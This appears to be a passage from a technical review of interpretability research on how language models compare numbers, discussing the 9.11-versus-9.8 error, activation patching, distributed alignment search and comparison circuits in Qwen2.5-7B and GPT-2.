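Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters that wrote a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. For each late layer, they measured how much its MLP block added to the lead of the sign that the model wrote, separately for plus and minus. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 pushed towards minus whichever sign the model was writing. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 strengthened whichever sign was already ahead. A similar test on Gemma would average layer 25's contribution to the margin separately over Yes cases and No cases. Equal contributions would mean that the layer shifts the threshold, and a larger push towards Yes in the No cases would mean that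 it works against the comparison.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that other recent instruction-tuned and reasoning models also have extreme preferences, some for Yes and some for No. It measures a model's accuracy separately on questions where the correct answer is Yes and where it is No, then reports the lower of the two, because an average can hide such a preference. On decimals, Gemma's average accuracies are 50% and 58%, but its scores by this measure are 5% and 15%.

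The bias may also be toward something other than the word. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains that a Yes-or-No answer combines a verdict on the proposition, a choice of word and a choice between the first and second options in the prompt. Also asking Gemma "Is a < b?" would show whether it is biased toward Yes or toward treating the first number as larger. Gemma mostly answered No on strings, so it does not answer Yes to everything, and a threshold fitted to decimals would make its answers on strings worse.

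### 9.8 and 9.11

The study of Gemma presents the model's decimal errors as examples of a well-known mistake, in which a language model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The usual explanation is that the model compares 11 with 8 as if they were whole numbers. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the mistake to tokenization, because many tokenizers split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11. But most of Gemma's errors must have another cause, because it did even worse on decimals of equal length, where comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers gives the right answer.

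Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the original mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depended on the prompt format. The question was always "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The model chose 9.11 every time when the question stood between the labels "Q:" and "A:", but chose 9.8 every time when only "Answer:" followed the question. The paper reports the error rate in the official chat format as 95% in one place and 100% in another. The numbers have the same tokens in every format, so tokenization alone can't produce the error, though it may make the error possible.

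Sandoval projected each layer's hidden state onto the vocabulary to find where the two prompt formats diverged. At layer 25 of 32, the most likely next token became "9" in the working format, but was "both" in the failing one. Since 9.8 and 9.11 both start with 9, this shows where the model began to predict a number, but not which number. Copying layer 10's attention output from the working prompt into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying it the other way caused the error.

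The paper's evidence is narrower than its 1,000 trials per format suggest. The model ran at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt mostly repeats the result. Of the four other pairs Sandoval tried, three (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, 3.4 and 3.25) produced no error in either format, and the same repair failed on the fourth, 10.9 and 10.11. The appendix gives the "Q:" and "A:" format as the one that works, which contradicts the main text. A table of other models lists error rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

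Prompt format still matters for the gap between probes and answers. Yuchi and colleagues put their questions to the same Llama model as plain text between "Q:" and "A:", rather than in its chat format. That choice may partly explain the model's 55% accuracy, and testing several formats would show how much.

### Models in 2026

Current models appear to compare 9.11 with 9.9 or 9.8 correctly. In a poll on the website of Opper, an AI company, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered that 9.11 is not bigger than 9.9. In a Japanese version, Opper's *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*, the slightly older GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 all compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly. Each model answered only once, so these polls are anecdotal. The question is also so widely known that a model could have learned the answer from discussions of the mistake of calling 9.11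 larger, and Claude Fable 5 described that mistake in its reply.

Some models have made the opposite mistake. Software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, but when 16x Eval asked which version was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its answer with decimal arithmetic. The correct answer can thus depend on what the numbers refer to, which a prompt containing only the two numbers doesn't specify.

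Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a wider range of number tasks. The paper cites the comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 as a mistake of state-of-the-art models, but it does not report results for that pair. Its experiments measured how long numbers could become before a model's accuracy fell below 90%. When comparing decimals, Claude Opus 4.6 maintained that accuracy on much longer numbers than the other two, while GPT-5.4 was strong on integers. The remaining weakness therefore seems to involve long numbers more than short decimals.

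On Number Cookbook, a benchmark of basic number tasks including arithmetic and comparison, a high reasoning setting raised Gemini 3's accuracy on longer inputs from 63.4% to 85.0%. It also lowered accuracy on shorter inputs from 92.5% to 86.4% and used about 21 times as many tokens. A model that writes out intermediate steps can convert 5.7 × 10^2 to 570 and then compare two ordinary numbers, so its answer doesn't have to come from the hidden state that a comparison probe reads at the end of the question.

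## Interventions that test which directions the model uses

Experiments that change a model's hidden states can test whether the model uses the information a probe finds in them. Such experiments have traced most of the computation behind a number comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and parts of similar computations in several other models.

### Patching one pair into another

Activation patching needs two runs of the same model. Hindupur and colleagues explain it with the pairs (60, 10) and (3, 10). In the clean run, the prompt asks for the maximum of 60 and 10, and the researcher saves the model's hidden states. In the corrupted run, the prompt has 3 in place of 60, so the right answer is 10. At one layer and token of this run, the researcher replaces all or part of the hidden state with its value from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

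In this example, the model's prompt contains 3 followed by 10, and the patch comes from a prompt in which the first number, 60, is the larger. If the patch has no effect, the model outputs 10. If the patch carries over the value of the larger number, the model should output 60. When a patch works, the model outputs 3, the first number in its own prompt. The patch therefore transfers the position of the larger number, not its value.

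A patch can change the model's answer in two ways. It can change the stored size of the first number, which changes the result of the model's comparison, or it can change the result after the model has made the comparison. Both produce the same answer, so the researcher has to tell them apart by where the patch works. At the first number's token, for example, a patch can only work by changing the size, because the model hasn't yet processed the second number.

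The experiments used two-digit numbers more than 10 apart. If the clean pair is (99, 61) and the corrupted pair is (12, 61), a successful patch changes the answer from 61 to 12.

Some of the wrong answers show that the model selects a position first and then retrieves the digits. In one case, the clean pair was (55, 70) and the corrupted pair was (55, 33). The patch replaced the whole hidden state at the last digit of the second number after layer 13, and the model answered 30. It had switched to the second position, taken the 3 from a token that the patch did not touch, and taken the 0 from the patched token, whose hidden state came from 70. This patch produced the intended first digit in 98% of cases but the intended whole number in only 11.5%. Two random last digits would match about 10% of the time, so most of the correct whole numbers may be coincidence.

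Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the score for such experiments:

IIA = patched runs with the predicted answer / all patched runs

The hypothesis is that the replaced part determines which number the model treats as larger, so the predicted answer is the smaller number in the corrupted prompt. Hindupur and colleagues scored the first digit of the answer on 400 pairs of prompts not used for fitting. Without a patch, the model answers every pair of two-digit numbers correctly, so the IIA is zero. An IIA of 0.5 is therefore a large effect, whereas a comparison probe can reach 50% accuracy by chance.

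### Learning which direction to replace

A hidden state has thousands of entries, and replacing all of them shows only that something in the state matters. To test a single direction w of length 1, the researcher replaces just the reading along it:

h′ = h + (w·h_clean − w·h) w

where h is the hidden state in the corrupted run. Suppose h_clean is (5, 1) and h is (2, 3). If w is (1, 0), the patched state is (5, 3), which takes its first entry from the clean run and keeps its own second entry. If w is (0.6, 0.8), the two readings are 3.8 and 3.6, and the patched state is (2.12, 3.16), almost the same as before. The choice of direction therefore decides how much of the difference between the two runs the patch carries over.

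Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the direction by training. It starts from a random w, patches along it, measures how strongly the model then favours the predicted answer, and adjusts w to strengthen that preference. The model's weights stay fixed. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses one-dimensional DAS to study grammar, and tests each direction on a sentence construction left out of training.

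A linear probe and distributed alignment search (DAS) both learn a weight vector w, but the probe's loss depends on how well w·h predicts a label, while the DAS loss depends on what the model does after h is changed along w. A direction that perfectly separates "first is larger" from "second is larger" gives the probe a low loss even if no later layer uses that direction. Training with DAS would not favor it, because changing h along it would not affect the model's output.

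DAS can overfit just as a probe can, which is why Hindupur and colleagues used 128 fitting examples after a trial with 16 did much worse on new prompts. They also repeated the search for the direction that encodes the first number, using a different starting point. With two-digit numbers, the two searches found nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.99) and the same IIA of 0.94. With three-digit numbers, the cosine was 0.82 and the IIA was 0.86 in one search and 0.80 in the other, so the data determine the direction less precisely for three-digit numbers. They ran only one search for each of their other learned directions.

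### How Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers

The algorithm that Hindupur and colleagues propose begins at the last digit of the first number. When they plot the hidden states there after layer 13, the numbers from 10 to 99 lie along a curve, but the model seems to use a single straight direction, u, that runs through it. The hidden state's projection onto u increases with the number.

The second number has its own direction, v2, at its own last digit. What this token lacks is the first number, and attention head 14 in layer 14 supplies it. Whatever the numbers are, this head attends from the second number back to the first and copies the first number's size. It writes the copy along a new direction, v1, and the residual stream adds it to what was already there:

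x = v1 f1(a) + v2 f2(b)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and f1 and f2 are functions that turn each number into a value along its direction. The two sizes are encoded separately, so a probe can compare them by subtraction. The directions v1 and v2 are almost perpendicular (their cosine is −0.08), while the first number's original direction, u, is much closer to v2. The head moves the first number from u to v1, which keeps the two sizes from interfering at the one token where both are present.

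The directions v1 and v2 span a plane, and a straight line in that plane already separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. The model could in principle get the answer from a linear readout at this point, but the result would be graded. The MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15 provide the nonlinear step needed to turn it into a two-valued signal.

Each neuron in these blocks computes two weighted sums of its input and uses one to gate the other. When the gate is closed, the neuron contributes almost nothing, so each neuron is active only in a certain region of the plane of v1 and v2. In layer 14, neuron 9459 responds when the first number is smaller than the second, but only within a limited range of numbers. Neuron 6150 only marks a range, without comparing the numbers. Neurons in layer 15 combine such partial results to compare numbers over the whole range. Their output is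 positive when the second number is larger and negative when it is smaller.

Several of these layer 15 neurons write along the same direction in the residual stream, a comparison direction that the model learned. After layer 15, the residual stream's projection onto this direction takes roughly one of two values, depending on which number is larger.

To find the neurons, Hindupur and colleagues patched the plane and estimated how much of the effect on the answer went through each of the 37,888 neurons in the MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15. The estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the answer. They did this once with the first number changed and once with the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 both times. Two random sets of 20 would share about 0.01 neurons on average. When they held these 12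 neurons at their corrupted values, patching the plane changed the answer significantly less often.

### The scores for each step

The table gives the IIA for the main patches. In the third column, the clean and corrupted prompts differ in the first number, as in (99, 61) and (12, 61). In the fourth column, they differ in the second number, as in (61, 99) and (61, 12).

| What the patch replaces | Token | First number changed | Second number changed |
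|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state after layer 13 | First number | 0.07 | – |
| Direction u after layer 13 | First number | 0.94 | – |
| Whole hidden state after layer 13 | Second number | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Direction v2 after layer 13 | Second number | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Direction v1 in the output of head 14 | Second number | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Direction v1 before the layer 14 MLP | Second number | 0.71 | – |
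| Plane of v1 and v2 before the layer 14 MLP | Second number | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Whole hidden state after layer 14 | Second number | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Comparison direction after layer 15 | Second number | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The plane is the best-supported step, because patching its two dimensions, out of 3,584, works nearly as well as patching the entire hidden state after layer 14. The number of successes differs by about 6 out of 400 cases when the first number changes and 15 when the second does.

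Hindupur and colleagues also tested the plane by setting its readings directly instead of swapping them between prompts. They chose nine values for each number, from 15 to 95, and wrote the average readings for each combination into the plane, whatever numbers the prompt contained. The model's preference for the first number changed across the plane much as expected from a comparison of the two values, with lines of equal preference roughly parallel to the boundary between the two classes.

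Head 14 supplies only part of the information about the first number that reaches the MLP block. Replacing the component along v1 in the head's output scores 0.46, but replacing it just before the MLP block scores 0.71. Both interventions use the same direction and token, so other heads or earlier layers must also contribute to that component. DAS did not restrict v1 to the space of vectors that the head can write, and 81% of v1's length lies inside that space.

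The comparison direction scores 1.00 when the first number differs, which is the kind of change the researchers used to learn it, but only 0.66 when the second number differs. A direction that encoded only which number is larger, and that alone determined the answer, should work equally well in both cases. The gap may arise because the model encodes the result along more than one direction. Another possible reason is that the patch has to move the answer from the second position to the first in one case and the reverse in the other, and one of these changes may be easier to make.

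### When a learned direction misleads

At the first number, replacing the hidden state's component along u changes the answer in 94% of cases, but replacing the whole hidden state changes it in 7%. This is the most puzzling result, because the full patch includes the change along u. The rest of the patch must counteract that change. Hindupur and colleagues treat the full patch as a reference and not as an upper limit, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

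A known weakness of DAS could produce such a gap. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first varies with the number, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is zero in every ordinary prompt. Let the clean state be (4, 0) and the corrupted state (0, 0). Replacing the whole state gives (4, 0), which has no effect on the answer. But if DAS chooses the diagonal direction, with equal weight on both entries, the patched state is (2, 2). The answer may then change because the second entry is no longer zero, even though the model doesn't use that entry to compare numbers in ordinary prompts.

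Other evidence makes this less likely for u. Two searches found the same direction, its reading rises with the number, and the later steps of the algorithm involve heads and neurons that Hindupur and colleagues identified by other means. The full patch may also fail simply because it leaves the first digit of 12 in place next to a hidden state from the last digit of 99. A stricter test would patch both digits of the first number. The evidence for the plane does not have this problem, because there the full patch works slightly better than the restricted one.

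Hindupur and colleagues learned the patched directions with DAS or took them from principal component analysis. They used their ridge probes only to see what was readable, so it is still unknown, even in this model, whether patching the comparison probe's own direction would change the answer. Marks and Tegmark's experiments on truth are a reason not to assume it would, because the direction from logistic regression changed the model's judgements far less than the difference of means did.

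Patches like these also test sufficiency, which is weaker than necessity. They show that changing the plane is enough to change the answer, but the model might still answer correctly without the plane, because later layers sometimes compensate when a researcher removes a component (the hydra effect). Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that they studied one operation, the maximum, on one kind of number.

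### Three numbers

When the prompt contains three numbers, the same model records at each number after the first whether that number is the largest so far. At the third number, head 14 of layer 14 brings in the first number and head 18 brings in the second, so the hidden state contains the sizes of all three numbers, each along its own direction. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compute whether the third number is the largest.

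If the third number is not the largest, the record at that token does not show which earlier number is the largest, so the model has to combine the records from several tokens. Head 27 of layer 20 does this at the end of the prompt, where it attends to the position of the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may check the records from last to first and stop at the first number marked as the largest so far, but they leave this mechanism for later work.

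IIA was too insensitive for these experiments, because many patches moved the answer without quite changing it. They used position recovery instead:

(margin after patching − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

The margin is the logit of the predicted answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's correct answer. At the last token, the recovery from a full patch rose from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20, the largest increase among the layers tested there. Of the three cases, the evidence is weaker for the one where the second number changed. Patches at the third number had little effect in that case, which fits the idea that the model had processed the second number earlier in the prompt.

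### Greater-than in GPT-2

In an earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced a comparison through GPT-2 small, a much smaller model with 12 layers. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to years after the start year minus the total it gave to other years. The score can range from −100% to 100%, and it averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

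The prompt in this task contains only one of the two numbers to be compared. The possible next tokens are the other side of the comparison, and the model has to raise the probability of some and lower that of others. A comparison probe would have nothing to predict, because the prompt has no second number to compare with the first.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the responsible parts. This method replaces what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections unchanged. They took the replacement from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. If a component normally raises the model's output for years after 32, this input makes it raise the output for years after 01, and the score falls. They found a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks (8 to 11). The heads attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. MLP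 blocks 9 and 10 raise the output for exactly the years above the start year, and block 11 mainly raises it for the next 50 or so. Block 8 affects the output mostly through the other three.

Hanna and colleagues then gave the real start year only to the circuit and 01 to everything else. The score was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6%. This is evidence that the circuit's components are necessary as well as sufficient, which the patches in Qwen do not provide.

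Each neuron in GPT-2's block 10 raises the scores of some years and lowers those of others by an amount that depends on the start year. No single neuron performs the comparison, but the sum of the ten most important ones begins to approximate greater-than. This resembles the local comparisons in Qwen's layer 14, although GPT-2 combines the neurons' contributions in the output token scores rather than in a single two-valued direction.

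Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the analysis with a different tool, a second network that imitates the MLP blocks using features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature had an effect only for start years from 6 to 14, where it promoted answers from 10 to about 30. Another responded only to the start year 11. Such narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than a general rule. However, Goodfire selected all the features on a single prompt with the year 1711, so the sample favours features that matter near 11.

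*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* also tests whether the model relies on linearly decodable information about the start year. At the end of the sentence, the start years lie in order along a curve in the hidden states, an arrangement that looks suited to comparison. Hanna and colleagues removed the main directions of this arrangement, and the model's performance barely changed. They also used a method called LEACE to erase everything about the start year that a linear probe could extract from the heads' output, and the score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Most of the behaviour therefore survived without the linearly decodable information, and they conclude that this structure may not fully explain what the model does.

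This result is compatible with the one for Qwen. Erasing information tests whether the model needs it, while patching tests whether changing it is enough to change the answer. Patching a direction can therefore change the answer even if the model can do without that direction. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) argue in *Beyond Components* that the parts of known GPT-2 circuits do act through a few directions each. They take these directions from the model's weight matrices rather than from the arrangement of the hidden states, so they may not be the ones Hanna and colleagues removed.

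The circuit also works on some other prompts. When the researchers disabled all other connections, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences in which something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. But GPT-2 cannot do the same for "smaller". Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32, using different heads and MLP blocks. Given a sentence in which a war ended in 1732 and started in "17", it predicts a start year after 1732, because the greater-than circuit activates when it should not. A direction or circuit found with "greater" prompts alone may therefore encode something narrower than the order of two numbers.

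### Sizes that the prompt does not state

A model can also compare numbers that it has to recall. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, which depends on their birth years, 1985 and 1987. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of three models: Llama 3 8B on birth years, death years and the latitudes of places, and Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on birth years.

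They fitted a regression to the hidden state at the last token of each name. The method, partial least squares, looks for a few directions whose readings vary together with the target, and five of them explained more than 80% of the variance in every attribute. To test the first of these directions, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state at the second name:

h′ = h + α v/‖v‖

For birth and death years, this intervention changed clearly more answers than adding a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was small, possibly because Llama 3 was barely comparing latitudes to begin with. It answered only 56% of latitude questions correctly even with the best prompt.

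El-Shangiti and colleagues measured success by the share of questions on which the answer changed at all, which is too generous. If the direction encodes the birth year, making Messi younger should turn some No answers into Yes and should never turn a Yes into a No. Counting both kinds of change together mixes control of the answer with disruption of the model, and the random baseline only partly separates them. The number of changed answers also depends on α, and they did not explore how much.

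In all three models, pushing the hidden state at the second name had an effect only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect ended at about layer 16, close to where Hindupur and colleagues found the finished comparison in the same model, after layer 15. Once the model has stored which number is larger, changing the size it used for the comparison should no longer matter. The agreement is suggestive at best, since the tasks differ and Qwen got no more than 58% of the birth-year comparisons right with any prompt.

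*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports a similar loss of influence in late layers. Patching along a size direction at layer 5 shifted the probability of an answer by 0.028, compared with 0.007 for a random direction. Late layers also encoded size in an orderly way, but patching them had no such effect on comparisons. The paper calls those layers causally inert and notes that Zhu, Dai and Sui had suspected the same of late layers in their own models. But the shift at layer 5 is small, and the researchers fitted the direction to only 26 data points in 4,096 dimensions, where countless directions fit perfectly. They also tested only one direction, so late layers might still use size in a form that this direction doesn't capture.

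Two quantities can also differ in their units, as with 570 grams and 0.6 kilograms. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used DAS to test whether models convert each quantity to a single overall size and compare the sizes, or compare the numbers and units separately and combine the results. Patching subspaces aligned with the separate differences in number and unit steered the answers more strongly than patching subspaces aligned with the two overall sizes.

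Scientific notation has the same structure, with an exponent in place of a unit. If models treat 5.7 × 10^2 the same way, they may never form the single accurate size that a magnitude probe tries to recover. That would help explain why Yuchi and colleagues got such poor results on close pairs when they compared two decoded sizes. Nobody has run this test on cross-notation pairs.

### Yes-or-No questions in six models

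Bhardia and colleagues made the widest comparison between models, selecting six that answered at least 98% of their Yes-or-No questions correctly. The clean prompts were questions with the answer Yes, and the corrupted prompts were the same questions with the numbers swapped. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time at the last token and measured how far this moved the answer from its corrupted value towards its clean value, with 1 meaning all the way.

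| Model | Strongest head | Its effect | Second strongest | Third strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

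They conclude that the Qwen models rely on a few localised heads, while Llama and Gemma distribute the computation across many. The table supports this for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head has about 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a larger ratio than in any Qwen model.

The layer where the Yes and No prompts separate is better evidence for a difference. In the Qwen models, the prompts formed distinct groups only after the layer with the strongest head. In Llama, the groups were already distinct at the input to layer 13 of 32, two layers before the strongest head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18 of 42, seven layers before the strongest head. So the strongest heads in Llama and Gemma probably pass on or amplify a signal that already exists.

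For the Qwen models, Bhardia and colleagues claim the opposite, that the strongest heads themselves create the signal. But a trained probe could succeed despite an overlap on two principal components. Suppose the comparison shifts the hidden state by 1 unit either way along a direction that otherwise varies very little, while the two main components vary by 10 units for unrelated reasons. A plot of those components would show a single cloud, but a probe would be right almost every time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction of greatest variation at the first number had too little effect on the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues used DAS to find u, a real example of a useful direction outside the main ones.

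Adding a direction to a head's output gives more direct evidence that the head matters. In Qwen2.5-3B, Bhardia and colleagues found the direction along which the output of each of the two strongest heads varied most, then added multiples of it to that head's output as the model ran. The difference between the log-probabilities of Yes and No changed almost in proportion to the amount added, and a large enough multiple often reversed the answer. The heads therefore seem to add evidence to a running total rather than send an all-or-nothing signal.

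The same model has separate routes to Yes and No. Head 12 of layer 20 feeds both of the strong heads in layer 24. One of these heads is the main input to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes Yes, and the other is the main input to a neuron in layer 31 that promotes No. This suggests that the signal at the end of the prompt partly encodes the answer word, but the prompts all ask "greater than", so the results can't separate the answer word from which number is larger.

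In every model, patching at the first digit of either number noticeably shifted the answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, this held for numbers of two, four and eight digits. The models clearly use the leading digit, so a comparison probe that relies on first digits may be picking up a cue that the model also uses, even if it is not the only one.

### Two heads in one model

In Qwen2.5-7B, Hindupur and colleagues identified head 14 of layer 14, while Bhardia and colleagues identified a head in layer 18. That head is called head 5 in the main text of Bhardia and colleagues' paper but head 15 in its table and plots. The two findings are compatible because the heads act at different tokens and appear to have different functions.

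Head 14 in layer 14 acts at the second number. It moves the size of the first number there so that later neurons can compare the two. Bhardia and colleagues replaced head outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their search could not have found this head. The head in layer 18 acts at the last token, where it probably collects the result of the comparison.

Their second method, path patching between heads, would probably have missed the connection too. It measures how one head affects another while the layers between them stay fixed. In the algorithm for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first head influences the answer through the MLP neurons of layers 14 and 15, which path patching holds fixed.

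The prompts are also different, which may explain why the two studies' results differ even at the last token. When the model has to write out the largest of three numbers, the important head at that token is head 27 of layer 20. This head is not among the ten strongest for Yes-or-No questions, although two other heads in that layer are. To write a number, the model has to find the token that contains its digits, and head 27 attends to the position of the largest number. A Yes-or-No answer requires only the result of the comparison. The different model versions and number lengths could also contribute, as could the solved example that only one study included in its prompt.

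To test whether the two heads are part of the same computation, a researcher could give the instruction-tuned model Yes-or-No questions and patch the output of head 14 in layer 14 at the second number. If the output of the layer 18 head and the final answer both changed, the model would be using one comparison for both kinds of question. If neither changed, it would have a separate way of comparing numbers when the answer is a word.
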